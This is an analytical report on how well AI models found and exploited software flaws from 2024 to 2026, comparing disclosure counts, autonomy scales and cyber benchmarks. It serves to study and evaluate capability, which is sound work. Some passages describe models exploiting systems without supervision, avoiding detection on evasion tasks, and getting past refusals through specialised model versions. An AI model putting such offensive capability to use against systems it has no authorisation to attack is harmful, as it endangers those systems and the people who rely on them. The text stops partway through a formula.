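Google's agent, Big Sleep, was a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's in-house team for finding software flaws. Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the team reported it to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day (Google Project Zero, 2024). According to SC Media, the researchers gave the agent an earlier SQLite flaw as a starting point, and it looked for similar ones. The find was still impressive because fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes) had missed the flaw.

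Progress in 2025 was fast but patchy. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes how the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in May 2025 to find a zero-day in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model produced about 50 false reports for every real one. Someone spending ten minutes on each report would need a full working day to reach the real one.

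Specialised systems did better. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, up from 37% a year earlier. By about the end of 2025, Big Sleep's public list had grown to more than 70 flaws.

The company XBOW tried its agent on HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws in their products. By June 2025, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The agent produced them all automatically, but the company's staff reviewed each one before sending it. According to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole field from November 2026, 72% of the 886 closed reports were genuine.

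That 72% appears to include 208 duplicates, real flaws that somebody else had already reported. Organisations had fixed 130 of the other flaws and accepted 303 more, mostly without fixing them. So about 49% of the closed reports described a real flaw that the organisation didn't already know about.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In early February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws in heavily tested open-source software, some of them decades old. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model found them without special tools or prompts. A reader commented there that Anthropic had described only three of the flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported a total of more than 500 zero-days.

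Ben Asher and colleagues at Anthropic then tried the model on Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. In two weeks they searched nearly 6,000 source files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. These contained 22 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic's staff checked the first few reports themselves, until Mozilla encouraged them to send everything in bulk.

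### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The number rose again a month later. On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found almost all of them without human help after an initial prompt.

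They also reported some costs, which few developers do. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. Those runs produced several dozen findings in addition to a 27-year-old flaw, so each finding cost a few hundred dollars on average. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw and several others.

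Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic wouldn't describe the rest. For some of those, Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

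Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In October 2026 it moved the project's members into a broader programme that security professionals can apply to join.

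The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first large check of Mythos Preview's accuracy. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produced 23,019 reported flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these more serious findings and judged 90.6% to be real. Anthropic gave no such rate for the roughly 16,800 findings the model rated less serious. The project's partners separately found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software.

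Reviewers have confirmed the model's severity ratings less often than its claims that the flaws exist. In April, expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. In the larger May sample, the assessors confirmed only 62.4% of the findings as high or critical. Maintainers were stricter still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined findings that both the model and a maintainer had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

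Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also questions what share of the findings are real. In about early September, Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed flaws listed 245 findings as withdrawn and 202 as fixed. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false. Five findings from one project are too few to disprove a rate based on 1,752, but they suggest that maintainers may reject some findings that a security firm would accept.

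By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed a total of 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview and the company's other models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some without any independent check, and knew of patches for 629. After the May update, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) about the small number of patches. He also objected that Anthropic withholds the details, and called it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Anthropic's totals can't resolve that last point, because they don't show what another model would have found in the same code.

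### Mozilla's own count

The Firefox count is a better check because it comes from Mozilla, which had to fix the flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) confirms that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 security bugs found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It bases a high rating on the type of crash and doesn't test whether an attacker could use the bug. A single high-severity bug usually isn't enough to take over the browser.

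Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across its April releases, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. Of the 152 that weren't among the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111. Roughly a third of Mozilla's 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models and a third from older methods such as fuzzing. Including the 271, Mythos Preview accounted for nearly three quarters of the month's fixes.

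The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. But with Mythos, Mozilla could find more bugs in a short time.

### The dated record

The table lists these results alongside those from a November 2026 search of the Linux kernel, which OpenAI reported in *A thousand fewer paths to root*.

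| System and date | Target | Number found | Share confirmed | Human role | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, October 2024 | SQLite | 1 | Developers fixed it | Researchers supplied an earlier flaw as a starting point | – |
| o3, May 2025 | Linux kernel | 1 | About 1 real report for every 50 false ones | A researcher ran the model | – |
| XBOW, June 2025 | Products on HackerOne | Nearly 1,060 reports | 72% of 886 closed reports, or 49% without duplicates | Staff reviewed every report before sending it | – |
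| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Open-source software | More than 500 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Firefox | 22, from 112 reports | Mozilla accepted all 22 | Staff checked the first reports | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenBSD | Several dozen | – | Almost none after the first prompt | Under $20,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Firefox 150 | 271 | Mozilla fixed all 271 | Engineers helped choose where to search and handled the fixes | – |
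| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Over 1,000 open-source projects | 6,202 rated high or critical by the model | 90.6% of 1,752 assessed | Outside firms checked a sample | – |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Linux kernel | About a thousand, going by the title | – | – | – |
| Claude models, November 2026 | Open-source software | 37,966 candidates | 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed | Outside firms reviewed about a sixth | – |

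### Why the counts don't form a curve

The changes in the "number found" column over time don't measure the growth of one skill. Even the two Firefox results, which look like the fairest pair in the table, aren't comparable. Anthropic wrote in May that Mozilla had found over ten times more flaws with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. The counts were 271 and 22, a ratio of about 12. But an Anthropic team ran the Opus 4.6 search from outside Mozilla, in two weeks. Mozilla's engineers ran the later search with their own system, which they had already tested and improved using Opus 4.6.

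The number of flaws per CVE record also differs. The 22 flaws from Opus 4.6 received 22 CVE records. Mozilla groups the flaws it finds itself, so all 316 in Firefox 150, including the 271 from Mythos Preview, share three records. Someone comparing CVE counts would wrongly conclude that discovery had fallen from 22 to 3.

"Confirmed" also means different things in different rows. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 Firefox reports described real bugs. Opus 4.6 would be 100% accurate by that measure, but only 22 of the reports, or 20%, turned out to be vulnerabilities. The 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard includes flaws that others had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

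The biggest problem is that most developers don't say how hard they searched. Suppose a company finds one flaw for every $500 it spends. At that rate, raising its budget from $10,000 to $1 million would increase its count from 20 to 2,000 without any improvement in the model, though the actual increase would be smaller because the easy flaws would run out.

Changes in effort may explain some of the odd patterns in the record. Anthropic's list grew by roughly 30 candidates a day between late May and about the start of September, then by about 190 a day over the next two months. Anthropic had newer models by then, but it may also have searched much more. Big Sleep's list grew only from more than 70 flaws in late 2025 to 87 in October 2026. Google's models improved over that year, so the slow growth probably reflects how Google used the agent.

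Companies also choose which results to announce, and a company that searches a program and finds nothing has little reason to say so. The published results are therefore best read as showing at least what models could do at the time. By April 2026, a model could find hundreds of real flaws in one of the most heavily tested programs in the world, but the counts don't show how much of that ability was new.

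### A scale of autonomy

Lbath and colleagues avoid the problem with counts by rating how much of the work a human still had to do. They based their scale on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system does | First shown for discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | – |
| A1 | Advises a human, who performs every action | – |
| A2 | Performs specific steps that a human sets out | January 2024 |
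| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a human prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck | October 2024 |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without human help | June 2025 |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works through many of them over long periods | July 2026 |

A human who checks the results afterwards doesn't lower the level. That is how XBOW's agent reached A4 even though staff reviewed its reports.

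A second scale measures correctness, which Lbath and colleagues define as precision. They couldn't use the share of a program's flaws that a system finds, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains.

- C0: most results are wrong, so the system gets no credit for its level of autonomy.
- C1: most results are right, but each is still worth checking.
- C2: results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published a figure for experts.
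- C3: results are as good as an expert's, in code that experts and fuzzing tools had already examined for years.

On these scales, XBOW was the first unattended system whose results were mostly right, at 72% in June 2025. That August, an unattended agent for Android apps reached expert correctness, with 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed. Mythos Preview did the same on heavily examined code in May 2026. Two months later, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the top level of autonomy when they found and exploited unknown flaws in other organisations' systems without human direction.

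Patching took a little longer, but by October 2025 agents could write and check their own patches unattended. So agents could already work unattended on all the tasks that Lbath and colleagues studied before the restricted models of 2026, and their autonomy had risen one level at a time.

#### How reliable are the ratings?

AI agents did most of the rating. They drew on more than 50,000 papers, company reports and other sources, and had to support each rating with a quotation. Lbath and colleagues also graded the evidence behind each result:

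- E1: the developer's own report;
- E2: a report with details that others can check, such as named targets;
- E3: confirmation by an independent party.

XBOW's result rests on the weakest kind of evidence. If we exclude it, the first unattended discovery dates from August 2025 instead of June, still well before Mythos Preview.

Two of the researchers then checked the agents' work by scoring 16 combinations of task and type of access themselves. They agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in only 10 (63%). They wrote clearer rules, had the agents rescore everything, and reviewed the new ratings against the sources. They then agreed with the agents on 107 of the 119 steps that they kept (90%). The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents were now following the researchers' own rules and the researchers were reviewing finished ratings instead of scoring the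 steps themselves.

The two researchers agreed with each other on 88% of the steps that both rated. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. They report a kappa of 0.83, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 29% agreement. A kappa that high usually counts as strong agreement, so the levels are clear enough for two people to apply consistently.

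#### Does the scale rule out a jump?

The steady climb is good evidence that some systems before Mythos Preview could already find flaws unattended. It is much weaker evidence that the skill improved gradually, because each level covers a wide range. A system that finds ten flaws unattended gets the same A4 rating as one that finds ten thousand. On this scale, Mythos Preview differs from earlier systems by only one step in correctness, from C2 to C3.

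The dates in the table are 9, 8 and 13 months apart, so they show no sign of faster progress. But nobody knows whether moving from A4 to A5 is as hard as moving from A3 to A4, so these gaps can't show whether the pace changed or whether there was a jump.

### How fast did others catch up?

Lbath and colleagues also recorded who could use each system. Agents that anyone can sign up for reached unattended discovery at C1 in November 2025, five months after XBOW. Expert correctness followed in May 2026 with a commercial product called Aikido Attack. A security firm checked what it had reported and found that 96% held up.

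Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched XBOW's unattended discovery of flaws about 10 months later, in April 2026. That month, the makers of the Chrome browser confirmed flaws found by an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The estimate of this lag ranges from 8 to 16 months if Lbath and colleagues set aside the earliest source at either end. Open-weight models reached expert correctness in October 2026, almost 14 months after the first system to do so, when 94.5% of the reports from a system using DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true.

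These delays are upper limits. They run until somebody documents a success on real software, which may be months after a capable model comes out. Benchmarks avoid part of this wait, because testers can run them as soon as a model is available. Lbath and colleagues took 104 record scores on twelve security benchmarks and fitted parallel lines to them, in effect

score = a + m(t − d),

where t is the release date, m is the common rate of improvement and a is a starting level that differs between benchmarks. The delay d is zero for closed models and the same unknown number for all open-weight ones. If scores rise by 2 points a month and open-weight models are 15 points lower at any given time, the delay is about 7.5 months. The actual estimate was 7.6 months, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 10.0. AISI and Epoch AI have published shorter estimates, of 4 to 7 months.

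On one test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview about as quickly as the shortest of these estimates would suggest. The Chinese company Z.ai released it in August 2026, four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison on browser flaws, GLM 5.3 developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. The comparison tested exploit development, so it doesn't show that GLM 5.3 was equally good at finding flaws.

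The speed is still surprising if Mythos Preview was far ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview's lead at 7 months. If open-weight models normally trail by about 8 months, they should have needed about 15 months to match it, but one came close on this test after about four. Perhaps Z.ai made a jump of its own, or Mythos Preview's lead was smaller on this kind of task. Either way, Glasswing's partners had only about four months with Mythos Preview before anyone could download a model that did nearly as well on this test.

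## How large are the jumps when successive models take the same test?

Counts of flaws found in real software depend on how hard each company searched. Researchers can avoid much of that problem and measure how much better a newer model is by giving it and an older model the same tasks under the same conditions. To tell whether the newer model is also better than the earlier trend would predict, they need scores from a series of earlier models, which few of the comparisons published in 2026 include.

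The tests also measure different skills. Some measure exploit development alone. Others give the model only a target, so it has to find a flaw before it can exploit one.

### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI's self-contained tasks require a model to identify a weakness in a system and exploit it, so the results combine both skills. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated how long a task, measured in expert time, each model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

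In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. A horizon that doubles every T months grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/T),

which is about 2.8 for the earlier estimate and 5.9 for the later one. Over two years, the difference is between tasks 8 times as long and tasks 34 times as long. The February estimate didn't depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model never moved it outside the range from 4.1 to 5.0 months.

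Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, but AISI's tasks were too short to show how wide. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them. To estimate a time horizon, researchers need to see where a model starts to fail. A model that succeeds on everything up to 12 hours would score about the same on these tasks whether its success rate fell to 80% at 15 hours or at 150.

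The models got these near-perfect scores even though AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task and uses simple agent software, partly so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, solved its one remaining long task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. In its larger simulated attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that models would do better with more. The newest models gain the most from extra tokens, so the 2.5-million-token limit may hide part of a jump.

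A rough calculation suggests that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are far ahead of the February pace. At that pace, growing from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes about five doublings, or 23 months. The two models came out only six or seven months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this comparison relies on six tasks, and AISI has few human timings for them. AI models may also find these tasks easier than their length suggests.

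### Two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model attacks in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences, and the model starts with access to the network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A harder range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment.

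| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, April version | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |

GPT-5.5 therefore matched the early version of Mythos Preview and did worse than the later one, as it did on Epoch AI's index. But with only ten attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes on The Last Ones about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower results differ in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

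AISI concludes that a notable jump can happen without a new release. A chart with one point per model name could omit such a gain or show it at the wrong date.

The size of the gain over earlier models depends on the scoring. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Its lead was smaller when measured by the average number of steps completed, which was 22 out of 32 compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The ranges were also easier than many real networks, because no staff or software actively defended them and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

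### Exploiting flaws that are already known

One of the largest jumps comes from a test by Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, and Anthropic tested whether the model could turn them into working exploits. It succeeded in 2 of 250 trials (0.8%). In the same test, Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials (72.4%) and gained partial control in another 29.

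This test measures only exploit development, because the flaws were already known. The 181 exploits must include many repeats, since Mozilla had received only 112 reports from Opus 4.6 about the entire browser. A model that can reliably exploit one flaw can score again each time that flaw comes up.

The 90-fold rise in the success rate is also a poor measure of how much the underlying skill improved, because an exploit usually takes several steps and all of them have to work. Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often as Opus 4.6 on the Firefox test and 10 times as often on a broader exploit test called ExploitGym. An early version of Mythos Preview completed 1.4 times as many steps as Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones.

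#### ExploitGym and ExploitBench

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two academic benchmarks that appeared shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 flaws, all since fixed, in the Linux kernel, V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and other programs. The testers give the model a description of each flaw and two hours to exploit it, with some of the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and Opus 4.6 on 15 (just under 2%). Mythos Preview broke into another 69 targets through a different flaw from the one it was given, which the benchmark counts as failure.

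ExploitBench covers 41 patched flaws in V8 and leaves more defences on. The model receives the faulty version of the program and the patch that fixed it. A computer then checks which of 16 attacker abilities the model has gained, up to full control of the V8 process. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so with any of them under the same conditions.

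In a third test, the models had to find the flaws as well. The targets were 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Attackers had stolen money from all 12 in 2026, after the models' training data ended. In a simulation, Mythos Preview exploited every contract and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

Cheng and colleagues calculate that the amount of money successive Claude models take has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. At that pace, it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, so the amount taken is a poor measure of skill. Exploiting one more contract can add millions of dollars to the total, and Mythos Preview had already exploited all 12 contracts.

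#### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI built its cyber index mostly from exploit tests such as these. It compared new models with the linear trend in earlier models' scores since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 1 to 5 months), and the April version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead (3 to 13 months). On the central estimate, the earlier trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score in November 2026.

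Epoch AI measured both leads from the same line, so an error in the line would move them in the same direction. The overlap between the two intervals is therefore weaker evidence that the leads are equal than it would be if their errors were independent.

The index also depends on judgments about what a perfect score would be. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its flaws can be exploited. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as the maximum, and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

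A more serious limitation is that much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sets of tests, and Anthropic ran the model on three of them itself: ExploitGym, ExploitBench and Anthropic's own smart-contract benchmark. The creators of ExploitBench did check the results and transcripts from their test. AISI's independent results on the fourth set, its ranges, support the view that Mythos Preview was well above trend, but the estimate of 7 months would be much less certain without the other tests.

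### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

The next large gain came from OpenAI. In its safety report for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said that the model, which METR tested in June 2026, could find flaws and build parts of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, rated the new model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's risk scale. OpenAI says a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

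Astra had crossed an important threshold by OpenAI's definition, but a rating can't show how much better it was than Sol. The security company Irregular gave both models the same tests. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses real phones, databases, networks and online services with their normal protections in place. Irregular doesn't plant any flaws or tell the models where to look. Some challenges require finding a new flaw and others require exploiting a known one, so the benchmark measures both discovery and exploit development.

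Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these results.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Irregular's predictions are therefore a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for these models. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges, so those do seem to be much harder. Irregular concluded that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's rating, which refers to many well-protected systems, not the best-protected ones.

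Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a phone. This is some of the most direct evidence that a newer model can find flaws an older one misses when given the same opportunity. It isn't conclusive, because a model can miss a flaw in one attempt and find it in the next. Irregular had also switched off one of the browser's main defences, so the exploit alone wouldn't have taken over a normally protected browser.

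#### A range with no planted route

AISI found an even sharper difference on a new range called Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose last run stopped because of a technical fault. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) notes that AISI had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public models.

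A jump from 0% to 100% shows only that the range is too hard for one model and easy enough for the other. Two models with a modest difference in ability could produce that result if the range's difficulty happened to fall between them. A model far better than Astra would also score 100%, so the result doesn't show how large the difference in ability is.

#### How even was the gain?

Raw percentages make it hard to compare gains on easy tests with gains on difficult ones. The formula behind the ECI suggests using odds instead. If p is a model's chance of success, its odds are p / (1 − p), so a 75% chance means odds of 3. When ability rises by Δ, the formula multiplies the odds by

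e^(aΔ),

where a is how sharply the test separates models. The difficulty of the test drops out of the calculation.

The table shows the size of the jumps on tests that both models took. The ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SRE-Bench scores are OpenAI's own, as listed in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |
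| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | Exploit development | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.9 |
| CyScenarioBench | Long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |
| FrontierCyber | Discovery and exploit development | 15% | 38% | 3.5 |
| ExploitGym | Exploit development | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% | 1.0 |

The gains range from almost nothing to nearly sixfold, so Astra's progress was uneven even within cybersecurity. Part of the variation comes from the tests. If the highest possible ExploitGym score is 65%, the odds of success on that test rose 2.1-fold instead of 1.7-fold. But scoring probably doesn't fully explain the lack of progress on evasion, since scores near 50% left plenty of room for improvement. Evasion matters because better exploits are less useful to an attacker if the target's security staff detect and stop the intrusion.

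The general trend of 14 ECI points a year, or about 3.5 points in three months, gives a rough comparison for the other gains. A 3.5-point improvement would multiply the odds by 1.3 on a test as sharp as WeirdML (a = 0.08) and by 2.1 on one as sharp as ARC-AGI (a = 0.21). Astra's gain exceeded 2.1 on four of the six tests. This suggests that its cyber skills improved faster than models' general ability usually does, though the same improvement would produce larger multiples on a test sharper than ARC-AGI.

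### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI has also compared models on a large search of real software. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which it published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated system that finds flaws, tests whether an attacker could exploit them and writes patches. In one run on the Linux kernel, the system confirmed 948 flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw.

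GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI adapted for security work and released to selected customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and turned 948 of them (55%) into working exploits. With the same surrounding software, the older GPT-5.6 Sol developed exploits for 166, so GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many.

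That ratio combines discovery and exploit development. If Sol had reproduced the same 1,724 vulnerabilities and exploited 166 of them, or about 10%, the whole difference would come from exploit development. If it had reproduced only about 300 and exploited 55% of them, the whole difference would come from discovery. We can't tell from the number of exploits alone which case is closer to the truth. If the runs had different budgets, some of the gap would also come from spending.

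The comparison is also between a specialised model and a general one, which can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of requests for advanced security work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of the same model, completed 95%. Sol scored lower mainly because it usually refused. A refusal on a cyber test looks like a failure, so a more willing model can score higher without being more skilled.

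In the same August announcement, OpenAI said it had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 similar flaws in the kernel of an unnamed popular operating system. If this was Linux and the searches were comparable, specialised training would explain at least as much of the rise from 166 to 948 as the newer model generation. Both conditions are uncertain, but the 5.7-fold increase isn't a reliable measure of the gain from one generation to the next.

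### When the test itself changes

Scores from tests with the same name may not be comparable. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. Bot Mutiny gives 32.1% for its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. But OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber when the company tested both on a new, more secure version of ExploitGym that it had built. The new version probably gives lower scores, which would explain the apparent drop from 39.5% to 32.1%.

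A model's score can depend as much on what the test rewards as on how hard the test is. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically to find and exploit flaws, but it scored lower than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal OpenAI test in which a model searches a program containing at least one known flaw. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports, and the score partly depends on the report. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than Sol on another OpenAI test, which rewarded finding severe new flaws and judging their severity correctly.

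On CyberGym, a security test where models have to reproduce known flaws, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%. Epoch AI suspects that this test is essentially saturated too, so these differences are weak evidence of which model is best.

ExploitBench saturated unusually fast. In May 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model that could gain full control under the standard conditions, and it did so with about half the flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September, but only 39% on flaws from June to August. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Astra may also have learned from public accounts of the older ones, in which case its perfect score would overstate its skill on unfamiliar flaws.

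Searches of real software avoid that problem, but nobody can repeat them exactly because developers keep fixing the flaws. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high-severity. Mythos Preview had found 180 in April, but Mozilla fixed those before GPT-6 Cyber began its search, so the lower number doesn't mean that GPT-6 Cyber was worse at finding flaws. The spring search missed many serious flaws, unless developers added them afterward.

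### An isolated break or faster progress?

Later models' results make it less likely that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the isolated break that AISI had thought possible. The best evidence comes from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, because models from several companies have taken it and Irregular told Epoch AI that the scores are comparable.

| Model | Date | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
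| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra had doubled Mythos Preview's score by September. If Mythos Preview had been a lone outlier 7 months ahead of an unchanged trend, other models should have caught up with it only around November. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had already become competitive with Mythos Preview on one exploit test, ExploitBench, before September, while producing about a third as many tokens.

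The pace was still irregular. Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Mythos Preview, and most of the later gain came with Astra. The scores fit either a steeper trend or two separate jumps at two companies. The early score of zero makes it hard to tell which, because a model can improve a great deal before it completes its first scenario.

Scores had also risen quickly before on Cybench, an easier benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that most models scored below 25% until late 2024, but the best score had reached 82% by November 2025. Mythos Preview then came close to the maximum, which leaves little room to measure further progress. CyScenarioBench may soon have the same problem, as GPT-6 Astra has already succeeded at least once on nine of its ten scenarios.

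## How much of the surge in discoveries comes from better models?

Newer models did much better than older ones on most of the shared tests of 2026, and over the same months the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled. Better models may not explain all of that increase, because a company that gets one often also spends more on searching, covers more programs and has more people check the results. Any of these changes would raise the count by itself.

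### Five factors in one count

One way to separate the causes is to treat the change in the number of confirmed flaws as a product:

N₂ / N₁ = m × b × s × t × c.

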